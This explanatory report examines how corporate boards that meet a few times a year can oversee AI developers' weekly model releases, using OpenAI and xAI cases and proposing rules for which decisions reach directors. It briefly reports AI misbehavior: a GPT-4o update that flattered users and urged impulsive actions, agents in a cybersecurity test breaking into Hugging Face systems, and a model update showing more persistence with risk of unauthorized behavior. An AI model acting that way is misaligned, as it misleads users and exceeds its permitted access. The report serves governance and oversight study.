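# Overseeing continuous AI model releases with a board that meets a few times a year

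## How boards decide and how AI models change

A board of directors, usually elected by shareholders, oversees a company. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the company's strategy and largest commitments, and has a legal duty to monitor its main risks. Most directors work part-time. They hold other posts or are retired, and they meet several times a year.

At a company that develops AI models, many of the main risks come from the product itself. A model that writes good software can also find ways into other people's networks, and a chatbot used by millions may respond badly to somebody in distress. A release decision is a decision to make a new or changed model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. A large developer now makes one about every week, often faster, while the interval between a board's scheduled meetings (the board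 cycle) is about 91 days if it meets quarterly. How many of these decisions directors can govern depends first on how boards work and what developers do when they change a model.

### Directors and executives

*The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard division of work, in which management runs the company and the board checks that it does so in the shareholders' interest. At an AI developer, the chief executive and staff decide what to train, how to test it and when to ship it. The board chooses the chief executive, sets how much risk the company will accept, and decides any other matters it has reserved for itself. Directors act as a body, so one who dislikes a launch can ask questions and lobby colleagues but ordinarily needs a board vote to stop it.

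Directors learn about a model from the board papers and the answers to their questions. An executive who works on it every day also knows which tests the team ran and which it skipped for lack of time, who objected, how near the results came to a limit, and what a rival is about to ship. Few people in the boardroom can fill that gap from their own experience. In Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025), the recruitment firm's annual study of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive is the only non-independent director on 65% of boards. Independent directors sit on an average of 2.1 public company boards, so those overseeing an AI developer may have other companies to oversee as well.

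Larcker and colleagues call this an information asymmetry and say it can be severe. US law lets directors rely on what management gives them unless there are red flags. The weakness is that management also chooses the type of information and how to frame it, and directors mostly respond. Larcker and colleagues cite a 2004 Deloitte study that found a gap between the information directors considered important and the figures they received. They expect AI tools to narrow the gap, since a director could query the company's own data instead of waiting for a presentation. But they also note that companies that send directors more information report longer preparation, and a part-time director's hours are limited.

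Boards may also lack the skills to oversee AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered about 600 directors of US public companies, and 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee effectively. Yet only 27% rated specialized expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in their next recruit, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture. These directors come from every industry, and a board at an AI developer may well know more, but it would still be reading about tests that other people designed and ran.

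### How a meeting works, and how often boards meet

The chair and the company secretary agree on an agenda with the chief executive, often weeks ahead. Executives and their staff write the board papers, lawyers check them, and directors commonly receive them about a week before the meeting. At the meeting, executives present, directors question them, and the board votes if a vote is needed. The secretary then drafts minutes recording what the board considered and decided, and the board approves them at its next meeting. Minutes tend to be short, but years later they may be the best evidence of what directors knew about a risk.

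Meeting a few times a year works for decisions about acquisitions or budgets, which can wait for the next scheduled meeting. It works less well for AI models, because directors receive their papers a week ahead, and the tests and plans described in them are more than a week old by the time the board meets.

Boards of large US companies usually meet more often than quarterly. Spencer Stuart found that S&P 500 boards met an average of 7.1 times a year, down from 7.7 a year earlier and 8.1 in 2015. Just over half (53%) met six to nine times, 14% met ten times or more, and 32% met five times or fewer, with a range of two to 28 meetings. Among companies that develop large AI models, Amazon's board met five times, Alphabet's (which oversees Google DeepMind) six times and Meta's twelve.

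Seven meetings spread evenly over a year would fall about 52 days apart, compared with 91 days for four. But Spencer Stuart counts special meetings and telephone calls along with regular sessions, so a board with seven meetings may have had four scheduled meetings and three calls about a takeover. An executive who wants a slot on a scheduled agenda may still have to wait nearly three months.

Committees, which are smaller groups of directors with a defined remit, vary more:

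| Body (S&P 500, 2025) | Average meetings a year |
|---|---|
| Full board | 7.1 |
| Audit committee | 8.1 |
| Compensation committee | 5.6 |
| Nominating and governance committee | 4.7 |

The busiest audit committee met 36 times in a year, or about once every ten days, so directors can meet that often when the job requires it. *Recent Developments for Directors*, by Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper, reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a committee, often audit or governance. But a committee that already has to review the accounts differs from a safety committee whose main job is to oversee the models.

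### What counts as a release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training on text, images and other data. The weights are surrounded by ordinary software, including standing instructions, filters, usage limits and account permissions. Changing any of these can alter what people can do with the model, and most are much quicker to change than the weights.

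A new model is the slowest and most visible kind of release. Training can take months, and the launch comes with a name, a price and usually a published account of safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale to software developers on September 3, 2026, is one example.

Developers can also change a model less visibly, by putting a new checkpoint (a version saved at one point in training) under a name customers already use. OpenAI does this openly with the label "chat-latest", which points to whatever version ChatGPT is using at the time. Making a new checkpoint takes more training, but the swap only requires redirecting requests, sometimes to a model that already exists. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator's copy of Google's notices, records that Google sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from December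 1, 2026.

Replacing a model's checkpoint can cause problems even when the purpose is minor. In June 2025 OpenAI replaced the checkpoint behind o4-mini to improve the length of its answers, then withdrew the new one less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Such cases are a problem for any scheme that sorts releases by what the developer meant to change.

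Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It costs much less than training a new model and can take hours or weeks, depending on the amount of data. The developer may keep the old name or sell the result as a specialized model. A specialized model can pose more risk than the model it was built from. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it describes as purpose-trained, to approved security teams for work such as penetration testing and checking that an exploit works.

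Changing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything, requires no training, and an employee can do it in minutes. OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant this way on January 22, 2026, to make it more conversational. Changing a model's settings is just as easy. Earlier that month, OpenAI had shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its levels, and accidentally shortened a third, the "Extended" level that users pick for hard questions. The company restored the Extended level on February 4, 25 days later, and the weights stayed the same throughout.

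Developers can change safeguards and usage limits just as quickly, except that a new filter takes longer to build if it is itself a trained model. Raising or lowering the threshold of an existing filter takes minutes. GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring that can stop a conversation for review, and loosening that monitoring would be a release decision even though customers would see the same model name. Usage limits cap how much any one person can do with a model, including a person who means harm, although they look more like a commercial matter. On October 29, 2026, for example, OpenAI doubled the allowance for its Work and Codex agents on two of its subscriptions, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

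Developers can also change who has access to a model without changing the model itself. A model offered to a few approved organizations can later be opened to everyone by changing permissions. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5; the company restored it worldwide on July 1 with a new safeguard, while a sister model, Mythos 5, returned only for approved US organizations, according to Claude Marketplaces' *All issues* (2026), a digest of Claude news. The reasons for such changes are often mundane. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that month that Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because computing capacity was short, but then kept it for subscribers on the more expensive plans.

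The last kind is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff or systems use a model. It often comes before any public release and can begin as soon as a usable checkpoint exists, without a price or an announcement. The model does work for the company, sometimes with access to the company's code and computers.

### One quarter of releases

The releases of autumn 2026 illustrate the pace. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and version 5.2 of each on November 9, according to its *Release notes* (2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two 5.2 versions are the same underlying model, so one training effort led to two release decisions. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4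 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's release dates come from its *Changelog* (2026) and, for later releases and ChatGPT, from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
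| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | New models |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | New model |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | New models |
| September 29 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | New model |
| October 7 | OpenAI | "chat-latest" | New version, old name |
| October 26 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | New model |
| By October 28 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | New model, selected users only |
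| October 29 | OpenAI | GPT-6 in ChatGPT, mainly for free users | Changed behavior, old name |
| October 30 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Rosalind, for biology | Specialist model, approved customers only |
| November 5 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Specialist model |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | New models |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New models |
| November 18 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | New model |

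The table covers 79 days, less than one quarterly board cycle. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for 69 of them. A board that met on August 31 and again on November 30 would have had no scheduled meeting in that time.

Headline launches are only part of the traffic. OpenAI's changelog for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, has 47 entries dated August 6 to November 5. That is 92 days, or one board cycle almost exactly. Fourteen of the entries put out a model, altered one, or changed who could use one:

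- Eight introduced new models.
- Three opened or widened access, among them the August entry that set up the approval tiers for security work.
- Two replaced the version behind "chat-latest".
- One repaired a fault in the way GPT-6 Sol and Luna read images, three days after their release.

That is one every six or seven days, more often than the busiest audit committee in the S&P 500 met. Because of the repair, OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The same advice would apply to any safety test with images run on the faulty version.

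About a third of the other 33 entries concern billing, access keys and dashboards, and most of the rest are features for software developers, such as faster processing, caching and extra voices. Directors don't need to hear about nearly all of these, but a few are harder to dismiss. On September 29 OpenAI let agents built on its service use a web browser. On October 23 it let those agents schedule their own follow-up tasks, and a week later it let customers use a model instead of a person to approve or refuse an agent's requests for permission. None of these changes is counted among the fourteen model releases, but each expanded what a model could do without somebody watching. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) include similar entries. For example, five days after Neon came out, Google made it available in CodeMender, a tool that finds and fixes flaws in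 code.

Models can also come out between the day directors receive their papers and the day they meet. Suppose OpenAI's directors had received papers on October 29 for a meeting on November 5. GPT-6 Rosalind, two image models and GPT-6 Cyber all came out that week, and the directors would have known only what management had chosen to tell them about those models in advance.

A tally like this measures pace but is a poor measure of danger, since a better image editor and a model for testing exploits each count once. It is also too low, because it omits changes that OpenAI made only in ChatGPT, such as the one on October 29. Developers write release notes for customers, so the tally also misses internal deployments and any system prompt changes that a company prefers not to announce.

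## Launches that directors learned about afterwards

Outsiders rarely find out whether directors heard of a launch before customers did. The best-documented cases of directors learning afterwards come from OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. Most of these might have stayed private if the board had not briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Former directors later spoke about it in public. Then a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and former directors and executives had to answer questions under oath.

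OpenAI's board at the time ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, so its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to shareholders. Musk's lawyers presented much of the testimony against Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle what anyone had told the board about particular models.

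### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, who had joined the board about a year earlier, said on a podcast in May 2024 that management had kept the launch from the directors. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She gave the same account under oath two years later, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal.

A second director, Shivon Zilis, supports Toner's account. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without any communication to directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony carries less weight than an unconnected director's would. Accounts differ on how Toner learned of the release, though in neither version did management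 tell the board. According to a Business Insider report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard of it because an employee had asked another director whether the board knew. That closely resembles how a director heard about a test in India (below), and the reporter may have confused the two.

Altman partly disputes this. In a January 2025 Bloomberg interview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #10*, he said he had "a different memory and interpretation". He then conceded that he had certainly not presented ChatGPT as likely to be a huge deal. It is unclear from his answer whether he told directors anything beforehand.

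The better defense is that hardly anyone at OpenAI thought the ChatGPT launch mattered much. Staff called it a "low-key research preview". Altman announced it as an early demo with many limitations, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored by it", as Willison recounts. One employee told The Atlantic that colleagues had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The technology was not new either. Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI, has pointed out that developers had been able to use the base model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. On that view, OpenAI had added a chat window to a model it was already selling, and few boards would expect to hear about that.

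Altman himself weakened this defense in the Bloomberg interview, where he also said that he had expected ChatGPT to go well from the start and had forced its release when colleagues thought it wasn't ready. A director would probably have wanted to know about that disagreement, however many users the company expected.

The launch would have been hard to catch at any scheduled board meeting. According to the Forbes account, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialized products, then reversed course in November when those failed to catch on internally. The final decision and the launch fell within the same month. Management could truthfully have told a quarterly board in October that the chatbot was shelved, and by the next meeting in January more than a million people would have been using it.

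An email would have been enough to tell the board about ChatGPT, and Altman did email directors about planned releases. On October 1, 2022, 60 days before ChatGPT came out, he wrote to them about a different model, one about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, before a competitor did, and promised to discuss it further at the next board meeting. Willison posted the email in July 2026, after Musk's lawsuit had made it public.

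### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. This panel was separate from the board of directors.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the panel's clearance on Bing users in India, who did not know which model they were using. This account comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the Indian news site Madhyamam summarizes. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting, and Altman had not mentioned it.

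Toner testified that the directors had learned that Microsoft had released a version of the model without the panel's approval, according to Local News Matters (2026). But the article calls the model "ChatGPT-4", and it is hard to tell whether only Microsoft's version surprised the directors or GPT-4's release did too.

What Altman knew is less clear. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, Altman may not have told the board because he did not know about the test. But someone at OpenAI must have known that Microsoft was considering one, because OpenAI advised against it. Someone also knew enough afterwards to mention it to McCauley, a director, who learned of it by chance.

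### Disputed approvals

In two other episodes directors knew about the model, and the argument is over what they heard about its safety review.

In the earlier case, from late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that the safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. This account also comes from Farrow, whose thread about the New Yorker article was relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. It rests on fewer public statements than the ChatGPT story, but documents could settle it if OpenAI published them.

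The other concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. Toner testified that it came out without a review by the panel and that Altman had told the board it didn't need one. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, similarly testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

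Toner's and Murati's accounts may conflict on whether the model was reviewed. The minor news site TokenFeed reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and then made sure the model went through the review anyway. If the model in Murati's account was GPT-4 Turbo, Toner was wrong that it shipped unreviewed, though she could still be right about what Altman told directors. TokenFeed's report is weak evidence for either conclusion. Murati is a useful witness because she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and said her complaint was about the "chaos" he created and had nothing to do with safety. However, she has since founded a competing company.

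"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman told the jury at the trial, according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI's future on the line* (2026). DW reports that when Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had misled people in business, he replied that he did not think so. Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor, the chair, and Larry Summers, had already defended him in 2024. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The Decoder reports that the firm concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. That finding concerns why the old board acted and is compatible with either side's version of the approvals. OpenAI has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot check whether WilmerHale examined the approvals.

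David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board cannot accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side in the lawsuit was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his answer assumed that its version of the facts was true. Still, his point holds outside the lawsuit, because directors who learn that one model skipped review have reason to think the next may skip it too, even if the first was safe.

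### Later launches

The best-known complaints about later OpenAI launches are about rushed testing and don't show what the directors knew. According to three anonymous sources in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure in 2024 to hurry the tests on GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, and OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the testing began. Storyboard18 reports that eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI gave its testers only a few days to check new models in 2025, when it was preparing to release o3.

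A lack of published cases at other developers would prove very little, because these launches stay unknown if directors and staff keep quiet. Board minutes are private, and serving directors seldom discuss what management failed to tell them. Toner first spoke publicly about the ChatGPT launch 18 months later, after the board had publicly broken with its chief executive. The India test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described it to The New York Times.

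A launch that directors learn about afterwards may not always be a failure. Directors at any large developer presumably find out about many small changes afterwards, if at all. The board has to decide in advance which changes it wants to hear about before release.

### Which notice rule would have caught them

Notice here means a message to every director before a launch. It requires no meeting or vote, so it can keep pace with releases, and a director who objects can still ask for a delay or a special meeting. A board could require notice of every launch, or only of launches above some threshold of size or novelty. Or it could only require staff to report any safety approval skipped for a model. The OpenAI cases provide a rough test of each option.

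| Case | Notice before every launch | Notice above a threshold | Duty to report skipped approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Only if a new audience counted | No, unless it had skipped one |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Only if the rule bound Microsoft | Only if the rule bound Microsoft | Yes, if staff who knew had to report it |
| Feature approvals, late 2022 | No | No | Only if the safety panel did the reporting |
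| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Only if the notice gave the review status | Only if the notice gave the review status | Only if exemptions counted |

Requiring management to tell the board only about launches it expects to be major can fail, because management may underestimate a launch. If OpenAI had had this rule on November 29, 2022, the day before ChatGPT launched, an executive could have applied it honestly and told the board nothing. The most optimistic bet in the office was 100,000 users in a week, and ChatGPT signed up a million people in five days. If Altman privately expected more than his staff did, the rule would still have depended on him to say so, even though doing so might have delayed his own launch.

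Thresholds based on the model itself, such as its size or computing power, would also have missed ChatGPT, because developers had already had its base model for eight months. The launch expanded the audience from programmers to anyone with a web browser. A better trigger would use facts that staff can check before launch, such as whether the model is new or whether more people will have access to it. Checking for wider access would have caught ChatGPT without anyone having to make a forecast.

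Such a trigger hardly reduces the number of messages, since it would have covered eleven of the fourteen model releases in one quarter of OpenAI's changelog. A board might as well ask for all fourteen, or about one short message a week. These take little work to write. The larger risks are that directors stop reading them, or that management sends them an hour before launch and considers its duty met. Some directors may not want them, since US law lets a board rely on management until it sees red flags, and a notice on file could later look like a red flag.

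Notifying directors of every launch would not have revealed the disputed approvals, because they already knew about those models. A duty to report skipped approvals is meant to address this problem, and it should produce far fewer messages, each worth reading. But it fails if the reports come through a chief executive whose word is in dispute, and McCauley testified that the directors had come to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman was telling them. In late 2022 Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the documents. A board could make that routine by having the safety panel send its record of each decision directly to the directors, including any decision that a model needs no review. Otherwise management can describe a skipped review as an exemption, which is more or less what Altman is said to have done with GPT-4 Turbo.

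Because Microsoft ran the India test, OpenAI's board needed additional ways to hear about it. OpenAI could have required Microsoft by contract to notify the board of such tests. It could also have given its own staff a formal way to report them, so that every director would have received the news McCauley heard after a meeting.

OpenAI adopted part of such a system soon after Altman's return. Under the framework it announced in December 2023, a testing team would report monthly to an internal advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Management would decide on releases, and the board could reverse the decision, according to The Edge Singapore. Directors can use that power only if they know about a release. At its autumn 2026 pace, OpenAI would have made four or five releases between monthly reports.

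## Which release decisions can reach directors in time

An email can reach every director the same day, but a vote usually needs a meeting, and most launches happen before the next one. A board can start by working out how far ahead it would learn of each kind of release and whether directors could meet in that time. Then it has to decide which releases are serious enough to delay until directors can meet.

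### How long a decision waits

If a board meets every T days and a decision is equally likely to come up on any day, the decision waits an average of T/2 days for the next meeting. That is about 46 days for a board that meets quarterly and 23 for one that meets eight times a year. The chance that a scheduled meeting falls within the next d days is d/T, for d up to T. If management plans to launch a model in 30 days, a quarterly board has a 33% chance of meeting first.

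Board papers go out about a week ahead, so a decision that comes up three days before a meeting has to wait for the following one. With meetings T days apart, the average wait becomes T/2 + 7 days and the longest T + 7. The chance of a vote within d days falls to (d − 7)/T, or to zero if the decision is due within a week.

| Including a week for papers | Quarterly board | Board meeting eight times a year | Monthly committee |
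|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 53 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| Longest wait | 98 days | 53 days | 37 days |
| Chance of a vote within 14 days | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| Chance of a vote within 30 days | 25% | 50% | 76% |
| Chance of a vote within 90 days | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Real board calendars often have uneven gaps between meetings, which lengthen the average wait because more decisions come up during the long gaps. If a board meets four times a year at gaps of 61, 61, 91 and 152 days, a decision waits 53 days on average, plus the week for papers. Executives can also affect the wait by finishing the safety tests before the papers go out when they want the board's view, or avoid the board's view by launching the week after a meeting.

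The number of decisions is also a problem. A developer that updates its models weekly makes about 13 release decisions in each quarterly cycle. At 20 minutes each, these would take more than four hours of a board meeting. The developer would also finish six more updates in the 46 days that the average update waited for a board meeting.

### How much warning each kind of change gives

A large training run gives months of warning, which is enough for a quarterly board, but nobody knows at that stage what the finished model will be able to do. Directors can decide whether to pay for the run, how well the company must secure it, and which test results would require them to review the model again.

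The more useful warning comes late, from safety testing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a level none of its earlier models had reached. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached that conclusion the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It then delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards, and confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Even with the delay, a quarterly board would have had a 22% chance of voting on the release at a scheduled meeting.

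Internal deployment gives directors even less warning. OpenAI staff were already working with Astra when the August results came in, and the company paused any internal activity that did not meet its new security requirements. It had also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A board that meets quarterly has only a 15% chance of meeting during a two-week pause. Directors who want a say over internal use have to set the terms before or during training.

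A voluntary US government framework may give directors a little more time. An executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design the framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The longer period would have raised a quarterly board's chance of voting in time from 25% to 91%.

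The 30 days end when outside partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before June 12, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It released the model to around 20 government-approved organizations on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It got clearance for a broad launch on July 8. If management had told directors when the talks began, they would have had at least 26 days to discuss the broad launch before it was cleared.

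A board shouldn't count on that much time, because 30 days is a maximum and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary in name only, noting that the export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 came ten days after the order. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), listed its coverage of models as one of the unknowns. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. A developer that does so could tell its directors on the day it gives the government access.

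Other changes leave directors only days or hours to review them. For example, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised paying ChatGPT users access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Directors have at most a few hours to review a new system prompt before it takes effect.

A board can make each release decision itself, leave it to a committee of directors, or let management decide and report afterwards. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024), so the second option already exists at a large developer. The table sorts releases by warning time alone, and the usual warning times it lists are rough estimates.

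| Change | Usual warning | Quarterly board's chance of voting in time | Who can decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Months | 100% with 98 days or more | Board |
| Releasing a new model after safety tests | Two to four weeks | 8% to 23% | Committee |
| Releasing a model the government is testing | Up to 30 days | 25% at most | Committee |
| Putting a new checkpoint under an old name | Days to two weeks | 8% at most | Committee if it can meet at short notice, otherwise management |
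| Opening a model to more people | Days | None | Management, reported |
| Using a new checkpoint internally | Hours to days | None | Management, reported |
| Changing a system prompt or filter threshold | Minutes to hours | None | Management, reported |

### Two tests of leaving small changes to management

In this table, changes that take more engineering effort generally come with more warning. Three incidents in 2025, one at OpenAI and two at Elon Musk's company xAI, show what can go wrong with a rule that leaves small changes to management and large ones to directors.

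| | GPT-4o, April | Grok, May | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Routine model update | Edit to the system prompt | Code change that brought back old instructions |
| Began | April 24 | May 14, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific | July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific |
| Ended | About April 29 | After a few hours | After 16 hours |
| Chance of a quarterly meeting in that time | 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

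#### GPT-4o

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The updated model was sycophantic, trying to please users even when it should have disagreed. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

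OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI launched it anyway, starting on a Thursday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

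Size was a poor guide here. OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update" and didn't announce it, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". No scheduled board meeting was likely to catch the problem. The best chance came before launch, when test results were good but testers were uneasy about something the tests didn't measure. A committee of directors could have asked about that in a short call, though it might well have trusted the test results too. OpenAI afterwards promised to let personality and other behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify.

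#### Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, somebody changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes Grok answering a question about a baseball player's statistics and then going on about white farmers. xAI called the edit unauthorized and admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

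The July incident was worse. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The cause is less certain. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) linked the posts to that change. xAI later blamed a separate code update that had accidentally added outdated instructions. Its engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible, including one, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". On either account, a few sentences of instructions caused the posts, and the model's weights may not have changed.

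Sending prompt changes to directors would not have prevented either incident. In May an employee bypassed the existing review, and in July, according to xAI, nobody knew that the code update would change Grok's instructions. A sorting rule only works on decisions that people recognize and submit. The board therefore has to act earlier, by requiring that no one person can change a live prompt and that staff test the complete set of instructions the model will receive, whichever team's code supplies them.

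Although the prompt changes took effect too fast for a board to review, directors could have dealt with the weakness in how xAI controlled them. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). More than four months passed between that incident and the one in July, so a board that met at least quarterly would have had at least one scheduled meeting in between, with time to prepare papers.

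### Sorting by severity, reversibility and novelty

A better rule is to sort releases by how much harm they could do, whether the company could undo it, and whether they are new in ways that existing tests don't cover.

Severity covers both the worst plausible harm and the number of people exposed before anyone notices. It doesn't depend on the version number. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, whose name marked it as a minor update to a model released 25 days earlier. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. A rule that sent only new model generations to directors would have left this decision to management.

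People also have to forecast severity, and they sometimes get it wrong. OpenAI underestimated the GPT-4o update much as its staff had underestimated ChatGPT. Novelty is easier to check, but almost every release is new in some way, so the question has to be narrow, such as whether the developer has a test for the behavior that the change could affect. The GPT-4o update added a new training signal based on users' approval, and OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreement.

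How reversible a release is depends on how long it takes to withdraw and what harm remains afterwards. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not take back advice that users had already acted on. A model that breaks into a hospital's network can do lasting damage even if the developer shuts it off an hour later. Releasing a model to a small group first limits the harm, because fewer people can misuse it before the developer finds a fault.

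These questions lead to a simple rule:

- The board decides if the company could not recall the release, or if the release is both potentially severe and new.
- A committee decides if the release is potentially severe or new, but not both.
- Management decides everything else and reports it.

If the staff who assess a release disagree about which level it belongs at, it should go to the higher one. Otherwise the executive who wants to launch can settle the disagreement by calling the change routine. The board can add numerical limits where it has good measurements.

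| Release | Sorted by size | Sorted by the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first at the Critical level | Board | Board, at a special meeting if necessary |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Management | Committee, as potentially severe |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Management | Committee, as new and untested for sycophancy |
| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | Management | Nobody, because the employee bypassed review |
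| Repair to image reading in GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Management | Management, reported |

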